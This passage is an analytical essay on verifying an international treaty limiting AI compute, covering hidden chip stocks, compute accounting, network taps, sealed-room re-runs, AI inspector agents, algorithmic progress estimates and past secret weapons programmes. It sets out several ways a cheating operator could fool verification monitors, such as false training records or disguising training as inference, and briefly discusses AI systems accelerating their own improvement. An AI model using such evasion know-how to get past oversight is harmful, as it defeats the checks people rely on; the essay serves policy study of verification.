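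The Senate has also passed a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The rewards could help expose chips that neither software nor customs records had revealed.

### How long hidden chips would last

MIRI knew of no good estimate of the failure rate of hidden chips, and the rate is hard to infer from ordinary data centres. Companies often replace working chips with faster ones, so the age at which they retire chips is a poor guide to how long chips last. A secret project would have reason to keep using old chips for as long as they worked.

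The failure rate matters a lot over a long treaty. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 300,000 after ten years. At 10% a year, about 174,000 would remain, and at 20%, about 54,000. A project might reduce its losses by repairing servers with parts from broken ones, or by running its chips less hard, which would also slow its work.

Owners of declared data centres could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If 5% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents failed each year, inspectors would have to confirm the destruction of 1.1 million annually. If 1% of those reports were false and inspectors missed them, 11,000 H100-equivalents would disappear every year, slightly more than the lower end of MIRI's guess for the whole world.

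## Whether known data centres could be used for secret work

A government that can't hide enough chips could do forbidden work on the chips it has declared. Inspectors might count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a more capable model. The operator could describe a forbidden training run as something harmless, such as a weather simulation, or leave it out of its reports.

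Diverting even a small share of the chips in declared data centres could be serious, because most chips would be there. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its government declared them all and then secretly diverted 5%, the forbidden project would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, well within MIRI's range for the number of chips that would escape registration worldwide. The buildings, power and cooling would already be in place, so satellite images would show nothing new.

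*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that Mauricio Baker and four colleagues published in July 2025, divides the inspectors' job into four parts. They have to establish that the operator did the work it declared, that this work was within the rules, that the known data centres were used for nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Chip-use verification covers the first three. A cheat will look for the part that is easiest to evade, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

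### Checking the operator's records

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this might work. It appeared online in 2026 as a working draft, and its author invited experts to find mistakes in it. Devices called network taps would copy the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The operator would keep the data, and the tap would send inspectors only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash. The hash would therefore commit the operator to a record of its work without revealing that record to anyone.

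Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the data behind each one to a sealed room inside its own data centre, and fails the check if the data is missing or doesn't match the hash. A computer in the room then re-runs the work. If the operator declared ordinary use of a model, the computer gives the same model the same question and compares the answers. If the operator declared training, the computer can start from one checkpoint (a copy of the weights that developers save at intervals) and test whether the declared data and code lead to the next. It then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example by looking up the model on an approved list, and sends out little more than a pass or fail.

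Inspectors don't have to re-run much. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and they check $n$ of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Suppose an operator files a million records in a month, and 10,000 of them (1%) are cover for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who re-ran 300 records would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the false ones. They would need the same number of checks if the operator had filed a billion records and 1% were false. If only 0.1% were false, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of catching one, and inspectors would need 3,000 to get back to 95%.

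This calculation assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If half the false records passed the test, 300 checks would catch the 1% violation only 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design its data or code so that a false record seems to reproduce correctly. Researchers have proposed extra tests to prevent this, such as making developers train on their data in a random order, but have tried them only in limited experiments. Someone might also invent a deception that none of the tests covers.

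The checks also have to be frequent. 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap on training within days, so inspectors who audited monthly would probably discover the violation only after the run had finished. To pass the timely-detection test, they might have to make several hundred checks a day, and governments would have to act on the results almost at once.

An honest record may fail the test too. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To reproduce an answer exactly, inspectors need to know the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divided the work among its chips and how many requests it processed together. One commenter on the working draft argued that meeting these conditions everywhere would make monitored data centres so slow and expensive that honest and dishonest developers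 would go elsewhere. The author replied that most software for running models already gives identical results under identical conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them, because each step of training depends on all the steps before it.

### Compute accounting

Re-running samples can show that the declared work is genuine, but some work may be missing from the declaration. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. One version uses the formula

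$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}},$$

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work.

For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and at peak speed each chip performs $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour. Suppose the operator declares $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of work and the samples confirm it. If well-run chips achieve 50% utilisation, this work would take about 5.8 million chip-hours. The other 1.4 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips working all month, would be enough for about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's cap.

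But an honest operator whose chips achieved only 40% utilisation would have declared the same total. If inspectors assume 50%, they will accuse some honest but inefficient operators. If they assume 40%, an operator that achieves 50% can hide a fifth of its computing. The right figure is hard to know, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the hardware and the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high efficiency and offer technical help to operators who fall short. This would make honest mistakes less common, but governments may not want to teach a rival how to run its AI systems more efficiently.

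Power meters and network readings can also be used to check what operators report. A reading of full power, for example, would contradict a claim that the chips were idle. Large training runs also tend to stand out because their chips exchange a great deal of data. MIRI suggests that inspectors could study sample workloads to learn which patterns of power and network use are innocent, but adds that such indirect methods are hard to make cheat-proof. Power use is only a rough guide to the number of calculations, since it also depends on the type of calculation, how much data the chips move and how hot they are.

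Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips will have a margin of error, which they think is tolerable as long as a small amount of undeclared computing can't do much harm. The margin might already be too large. An error of 2% across the world's chips would amount to about 440,000 H100-equivalents, close to the top of MIRI's range for unregistered chips.

### Combining six kinds of evidence

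Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Existing chips are probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The best versions require manufacturers to redesign equipment |
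| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical readings with declared work and re-run samples | Readings give only a rough measure of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A cheat may use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declared work | Some staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

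The first three layers need new technology. Network taps, for instance, would have to record random samples or process data as it passed, because there would be too much to store. A connection between servers might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and the links between individual chips carry roughly ten times as much.

The three human layers could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send all the relevant staff on regular visits to an office that inspectors control. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could say whether their company's declarations about their own projects were true. A large violation would normally involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Even if AI systems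 did most of the research, people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres.

How much protection the six layers give depends on whether they fail independently. Nobody has measured how likely each layer is to catch a violation, but suppose the chance were 50%. If the layers were fully independent, all six would miss a violation only 1.6% of the time. If they gave only as much protection as two independent layers, they would miss 25% of violations. A government could weaken several layers at once by assigning the work to a few carefully vetted people, which would make the whistleblower programme and the interviews less effective and spying harder. A government that controlled the design of its own chips might also be able to weaken more than one of the technical layers.

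Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent" and say they could outline a plausible answer to every means of evasion they identified. They base this on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and their paper had not been peer reviewed. They expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress, and they want experts to try to break each design before governments rely on it. The human layers have precedents in other industries and treaties, but it is unclear how reliable they would be against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty.

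### The Oxford scheme

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask whether verification could still work under pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

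Under the scheme, two governments would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre, which both could trust to analyse confidential data without revealing it. This division makes sense because a device that does only one job is easier to inspect than a general-purpose computer. The devices could collect evidence in thousands of places, while the governments concentrated their most expensive security measures on the mutually verified data centre.

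Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify compliance with detailed rules about data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They don't think this requires speculative advances in technology, since cryptography already lets computers across the internet verify one another. No such system was in operation, so this is a judgement about what engineers could build. It also isn't fully independent confirmation of what Baker and colleagues found, because Baker's co-author Miles Brundage contributed to both studies.

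The Oxford study gives a less hopeful forecast for AI in weapons and other mobile military devices, where verification would remain limited even after five years. A secret project to build superintelligence would probably need data centres, so this gap may not matter much in itself. It would matter more if governments responded by exempting all military computing, because a state could then move the forbidden work into an exempt data centre.

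### Training that looks like ordinary use

Training used to be easier to distinguish from inference. Early language models learned mainly by predicting the next word in large collections of text, which involves different computation from answering a customer's question. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

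Reinforcement learning makes several safeguards less useful. Most of the time, the power and network readings of a cluster doing it may look like those of a busy chatbot. MIRI suggests limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips, since large training runs usually need fast ones, but reinforcement learning depends on them less because the attempts at each problem can run largely separately. One defence against false training records is for the developer to put all the training data in a random order beforehand, which isn't possible if the model produces that data as it learns.

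Re-running samples could still help. The weights change repeatedly during reinforcement learning, whereas the model that serves customers usually stays the same for weeks. If the rules required every answer to come from an approved model with fixed weights, a developer secretly training a new one would have records that the approved model couldn't reproduce.

However, a cheating operator could leave an approved model unchanged and use it for a forbidden purpose, such as doing AI research or writing training examples for another model at a hidden site. Every sample would reproduce exactly, because the operator did run the approved model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats this as the hardest violation to catch. To detect it, inspectors would have to judge what the work was for. The draft proposes that AI "inspector agents" read the samples in the sealed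 room, where they could study confidential material and report only a verdict.

These agents would make mistakes. If they checked 300 records a day in each of 100 data centres and wrongly flagged one honest record in a thousand, they would raise 30 false alarms every day. One commenter thought a cheat could keep its violations within the usual rate of errors until inspectors learned to ignore them. According to the draft, inspectors won't deter anyone if they excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every malfunction as a breach. The draft calls for a procedure that reliably distinguishes malfunctions from breaches, but doesn't yet provide one.

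The draft suggests starting by verifying inference and auditing finished models, until training is easier to verify. Such audits would work for models that companies intend to sell, but they would do little about a secret project, which would not hand over its model.

### Protecting trade and military secrets

To check how a data centre is used, inspectors need evidence about some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. Armies and intelligence agencies would also worry about revealing their plans or what they know about other countries. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements.

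The usual technical way to protect secrets during inspections is to let a lot of information into a sealed room and almost none out. A pass-or-fail result is one bit, so inspectors who received 300 results every day for ten years would learn about 1.1 million bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains about seven million times as much, so inspectors couldn't steal it this way.

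Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because a few bits might be enough to reveal whether an intelligence agency was studying a particular target. A malicious device could also send information through deliberate failures. The working draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate before they investigate.

Verification may also conflict with promises to customers. Some AI companies offer not to keep customers' questions, but inspectors can't re-run a conversation without a stored copy. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. They estimate that storage would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model, so the difficulty is mostly privacy.

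Governments may also suspect that verification equipment could be used against them. A rival could design a sensor to spy on a data centre, or use a lock meant to block forbidden work to shut down legal work during a crisis. To reduce these risks, both sides could take apart a random sample of the devices, watch how they are made and keep them off the internet. For locks that can switch chips off, Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve each use. They also describe a version in which the data centre's owner issues the permission and inspectors can see it but not refuse it. This would protect the owner from sabotage, but inspectors could only report a violation, not stop it.

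### Whose hardware can both sides trust?

The simplest approach would be to have AI chips report what they are computing, and some chips already have security features that might help. In a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute used these features to run confidential safety evaluations. The partners in that trial were cooperating, but checks under a treaty would have to work even if the state that owns the chips tried to tamper with them, perhaps with the manufacturer's help.

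Security features have often failed much easier tests. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security component in 2020. Faults in a chip's design often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore favour separate monitoring devices for existing chips.

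The two sides would still have to agree on who makes those devices. The inspectors can't trust a device the operator made, and the operator can't be sure that the inspectors' device isn't stealing its data. Taking samples apart may not reveal tampering. The working draft cites researchers who showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing the circuit's layout. The change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A commenter thought that testing the chip's output would expose this trick, but agreed that attackers can be very creative. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and according to the draft they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

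The draft recommends largely giving up on that goal and having the operator, the inspectors and a third party each put their own computer in the sealed room. All three computers would perform the same check, and no result would leave the room unless they agreed. The operator could deceive the inspectors only by corrupting their computer, which it did not make, and the inspectors could steal secrets only by getting a message past equipment that the operator controls. Both sides would have to trust only simple parts, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light, which they could examine under a microscope.

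This arrangement might also be used to run the Oxford scheme's mutually verified data centre. It seems more promising than a single trusted chip, but disputes would be slow to resolve. If the three computers disagreed, the two governments would have to find out whether a computer had broken down or been tampered with, and a cheat would benefit from the delay.

### What engineers have tried

Several parts of such a system exist as experiments. The working draft presents software that exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, by imitating the order in which the original chips added their numbers. The software was a proof of concept and had not been optimised for speed. Another team built an inspector agent from Anthropic's Claude. In a demonstration, it distinguished training from inference using readings such as power, memory use and temperature, but the draft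 does not report any attempt to fool it.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying how to tap the fast fibre links inside data centres. It has also begun experiments on memory wiping, in which inspectors fill a computer's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back. If the computer can return them quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. The draft estimates that wiping the main memory of a few hundred AI chips would take tens of minutes and wiping their storage drives would take hours.

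Cryptographers are working on a way to avoid the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips could produce about 300 proofs a day, enough for the sampling example above. According to the draft, each proof for a model a hundred times larger should take about ten times as long, so 30 chips might be enough. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't exactly match the rounding in ordinary AI chips, and they cover inference, not training.

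The draft lists a first prototype of the complete system as a future step. It proposes that a team of experts then try to run undeclared work on the monitored chips and get the results out unnoticed. This trial would give governments their first measurement of how much computing a cheat could divert, which they can now only estimate. They would also learn how often they would need MIRI's fallback of switching off chips that they can't verify.

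## Whether a small hidden stock of chips would be enough

Hidden or diverted chips matter only if there are enough of them to build a dangerous AI system. Nobody knows how many that would take, but a company's past training run gives a rough idea.

### Repeating the largest known training run

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The time a hidden stock would need to repeat it is

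$$T = \frac{F}{N \times s \times u},$$

where $F$ is the size of the run, $N$ the number of H100-equivalents, $s$ the peak speed of each ($10^{15}$ FLOP per second) and $u$ the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 chips perform $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second and would finish in about a month. Ten thousand chips would take about four years.

Better algorithms shorten these times. The table shows how long the same capability would take to train after three years of progress, at three of the rates that researchers have proposed:

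| Hidden H100-equivalents | With Grok 4's methods | After 3 years at 3× a year | After 3 years at 6× a year | After 3 years at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 54 days | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 18 months | 10 weeks | 2 days |
| 16 | 2,500 years | 92 years | 11 years | 4 months |

The bottom row is theoretical, because 16 chips would not have enough memory to train a model of that size in the usual way.

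The starting figures are approximate too. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would take 10,000 chips 2.8 years instead of four. Both estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. But an error of this size matters much less than the choice of column.

A patient project could also finish sooner by waiting. If it would need $R$ years to train the model today, and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a project that waits $t$ years before it starts training finishes after

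$$t + \frac{R}{g^{t}}$$

years. At 3× a year, a project with 10,000 chips would do best to wait 16 months and then train for 11, finishing in 27 months instead of four years. One with 1,000 chips could finish in just over four years. This assumes that the project gets the better algorithms without having to develop them, and that they work as well on its small stock as on a large one.

Matching Grok 4 would not in itself be dangerous, since companies have already trained more capable models without a catastrophe. If a dangerous system required ten times as much compute, all the times in the table would be ten times longer. Progress at 3× a year would offset that increase in about two years, and progress at 20× a year would offset it in about nine months.

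The compute required might be much larger still. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and if this continued until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. With Grok 4's methods, 500,000 hidden chips would take more than 200 years to complete a training run 3,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

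### The work before the final run

The calculation so far covers only the final training run. Before that, developers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work, and these experiments may use most of their research compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than its predecessor, including experiments, even though its final run was smaller. It puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about \$5 billion in 2024 and a projected \$9 billion in 2025. By comparison, Grok 4's final run cost about \$490 million.

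At roughly \$2 per H100-hour, the price Epoch AI used for Grok 4, \$9 billion pays for about 4.5 billion H100-hours. A project with 500,000 hidden chips could do that much computing in a year, but one with 10,000 would need about 50 years. This helps explain how Plan A can predict that a project with 500,000 chips would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, even though it could repeat Grok 4's final training run in a month.

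A secret project would not have to develop as many products as OpenAI, and it could skip most of the failed experiments by copying known methods. But it would need to know those methods in detail. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. It concludes that part of the know-how is proprietary and spreads more slowly than people often assume. In the worst case, a project with 10,000 chips would need 61 times as much compute as the best developers, and the run that takes 54 days in the table would take about nine years. A state could avoid much of this delay by recruiting people from a leading company.

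### How quickly the requirement falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. It fitted an equation relating each model's accuracy to its size, training data and date, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it left out later techniques such as reinforcement learning.

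Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure closer to what people use AI for. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability, $C$, and assumed that it depends on training compute, $F$, as follows:

$$C = k \log F + b.$$

Here $k$ is how much a model gains from extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. With their estimates of 0.297 for $\Delta b$ and 0.168 for $k$, this factor is about 6.

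The weak point is $k$, which could be estimated from only 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama. The estimated rate was 4× a year for one family and 20× for another, and the full range was 1× to 50×. The sample was meant to exclude distilled models, because their compute figures leave out the compute used to train the stronger models they learned from.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index, Scher measured how fast the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. He included distilled models because a developer that wants to catch up can use them.

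A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had made later progress look faster than it was. Scher reran the analysis without two of them. The average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. It was harder to answer the objections that newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models do better partly by using more compute per answer, which the study does not count. Still, the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. The commenter guessed that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release would take about 13 times less compute, and Scher guessed 20 times less.

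| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, pre-training only | 3× | 1.8× to 6× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across many tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with existing models | 16× to 60× (overall guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's own best guess is 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The cost of running models somewhat supports lower figures. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen 9× to 900× a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the part due to better algorithms is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training. It warns that this evidence comes from only two tests and a small group of open models.

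Scher's measure seems the most relevant to a secret project trying to match existing models, because the project could learn from them and from published research. But nobody has built superintelligence, so the project would have no model to catch up with at that level. Under a full halt, a hidden project might progress quickly until it matched the last legal models and then slow down. Under Plan A, the legal models would keep improving, so the project could keep copying them for longer unless regulators could prevent distillation.

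### Would progress continue in secret?

If governments stopped open research, a hidden project could still use everything published beforehand, but it would have to find most later improvements itself. How much progress it could make depends on where past progress came from.

Some of the efficiency gains from newer methods depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. In small experiments of $10^{15}$ FLOP, the transformer needed about six times less compute for the same result. At $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. The paper extrapolates that at $10^{23}$ FLOP, newer methods together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. It attributes nearly all the gain at that scale to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance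 between a model's size and its training data. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs.

If progress depends on ever larger runs, a secret project that couldn't enlarge its runs would soon stop gaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, and capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. It adds that researchers with fixed compute might instead learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

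The evidence for this bottleneck is limited. The transformer experiments used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the figure for $10^{23}$ extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. As Epoch AI notes, AI also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was important. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning. A secret project would struggle to hire many data suppliers without attracting attention, although it could generate some of the data with existing models.

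Progress in secret would therefore probably be slower than in the open, but there is no good estimate of how much slower. MIRI's guess about removing the top 500 researchers implies progress by a factor of 1.44 a year. After three years of progress at that rate, 10,000 chips would need 16 months to match Grok 4, instead of 54 days at the open rate. After ten years, they would need 38 days.

### Inventing better methods on a few chips

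A small stock might be enough for research even if it was too small for the final run. The earlier finding that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed fewer than 16 H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had required. About half needed no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about 28 hours.

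Some innovations require many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. One method for dividing a model among chips still required the equivalent of about 50 H100s, because showing that it worked required many chips.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Barnett's figures come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each idea built on, and much of the later testing on larger models. The figures also exclude anything that closed companies such as OpenAI kept secret, and all the techniques that developers use after pre-training. They therefore understate how much compute researchers used, though not necessarily how much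 they needed, since researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. A team at the University of Chicago reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This seems to conflict with how little compute the original transformer experiments used. Perhaps a small group can invent such a method but not tell how valuable it is. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so someone with 16 chips could not have seen most of it.

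Small-scale research may also be getting harder. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware capacity used by about 2.1. If those trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would require about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is the treaty's cap on a single training run. A project with 10,000 hidden chips could still do that much computation in about three days, but a group with 16 chips would need about five years for each innovation.

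### Spreading one run over many sites

A hidden project might try to spread its chips across several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every small adjustment to the weights, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each group make many adjustments on its own before sharing results, which reduces communication enough for developers to train over the internet.

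*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already used such methods across continents to train models with up to 10 billion weights, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. They might, because one family of them, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), tolerates sites that drop in and out and becomes more effective as models get larger.

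This exposed a gap in MIRI's draft treaty. A project could place thousands of chips in small clusters, each below the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Linking them for a single run was already illegal, but if inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI studied the problem with a simulator that uses published experiments to predict how well training would work across many small sites. In April 2026 it changed the definition of a registered cluster to include any with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so under the old rule a site could have far more memory than 16 H100s without exceeding the limit on computing capacity. MIRI calculates that under the new definition, secretly training a frontier-scale model across many small sites would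 cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

The extra cost would not deter a rich state, but the extra sites might. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it very likely that someone would report it. These figures are uncertain because the simulator extrapolates to larger training runs than anyone has attempted. They are also for frontier-scale training, and the number of sites needed would fall as algorithms improved.

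Repeating Grok 4's training run within a year would take about 40,000 chips, or 2,500 sites with 16 chips each, even if splitting up the work wasted nothing. If the memory limit required five times as many sites, the project would need more than 12,000. Three years of progress would reduce that to about 460 sites if the computation needed fell threefold each year, or to about 60 if it fell sixfold. A state could probably staff 60 sites with people it trusted.

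In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could respond by lowering the size limit further, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. But a capable state might disguise its traffic. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) also recommends tracking chips and looking for suspicious payments, which would work however widely the chips were spread.

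### Starting from someone else's model

A secret project could skip training, the most expensive part of the work, by stealing a powerful model's weights from a company or downloading them if the developer had published them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary storage drive.

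The project would then need compute only for further training. The draft treaty limits this to $10^{23}$ FLOP, which ten thousand hidden chips could reach in seven hours. Even 16 chips could do that much computation in six months, though a large model might not fit in their memory. Nobody knows whether this much further training could turn a model that is safe today into a dangerous one. If it could, a hidden stock far too small to train the original model would be enough.

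Distillation is a similar but more limited shortcut. In an early example, researchers used 3% of the original compute to train a smaller version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of its performance. But distillation mainly lets a project approach the level of the model it copies. A secret project could use it to reach the frontier with less compute, but would need other methods to reach superintelligence.

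The head start would be most dangerous if the stolen or published model could do AI research. If each copy needed eight chips, a project with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies day and night, equal to about a quarter of the technical staff at the leading AI companies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could keep improving their own software at an accelerating rate, they could become extremely powerful very quickly despite limits on hardware.

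Whether a small hidden stock of chips would be enough depends largely on how much further research improves efficiency. Economists model this with a number $r$, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement lets the AI systems do so much more research that the next one comes sooner. If $r$ is below 1, progress gradually slows. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

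Epoch AI explains that even these estimates may be too low or too high. If algorithms are improving faster than 3× a year, the models underestimate what researchers are achieving, and $r$ should be higher. But $r$ should be lower if much of the past improvement came from larger training runs, because the models then overestimate the contribution of research. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

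This shortage would limit a secret project more than a leading company, because the chips running its AI researchers would not be available for experiments. If it split its 10,000 chips evenly between the two uses, it would have 625 AI researchers sharing 5,000 chips for experiments, or eight chips each. About that much hardware was enough for half the innovations on Barnett's list, but it is far too little to test many of them at scale.

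Governments could do little about a dangerous model once it had spread. Barnett considers its release almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted.

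## What past secret weapons programmes show about detection and response

If a small hidden stock of chips might be enough to build a dangerous AI system, the outcome depends on how soon other governments find the project and what they do next. No treaty limits AI development yet, so there are no breaches to study. Secret weapons programmes are the nearest substitute. The table shows the time from the decision to begin each programme, or the start of the work, to when a foreign government or inspectorate had strong evidence of it. Many of the dates are approximate.

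| Programme | Start | Discovery | Means of discovery | Detection time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, hidden from the Soviet Union | 1942 | 1943 | Spies | 1 year | The Soviet Union copied the bomb and tested it in 1949 |
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | 1955 | 1960 | American intelligence | 5 years | American pressure failed to stop the programme |
| Soviet biological weapons, banned by a 1972 convention | 1973 | 1989 | A defector | 16 years | Private protests, some visits, and an admission in 1992 |
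| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War | 10 years | UN inspectors dismantled it |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | IAEA inspections and American intelligence | 3 years | A deal in 1994, withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | Intelligence agencies and Iranian dissidents | 2 years | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 |
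| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | 6 years | Israel bombed it within months |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 years | As for Natanz |
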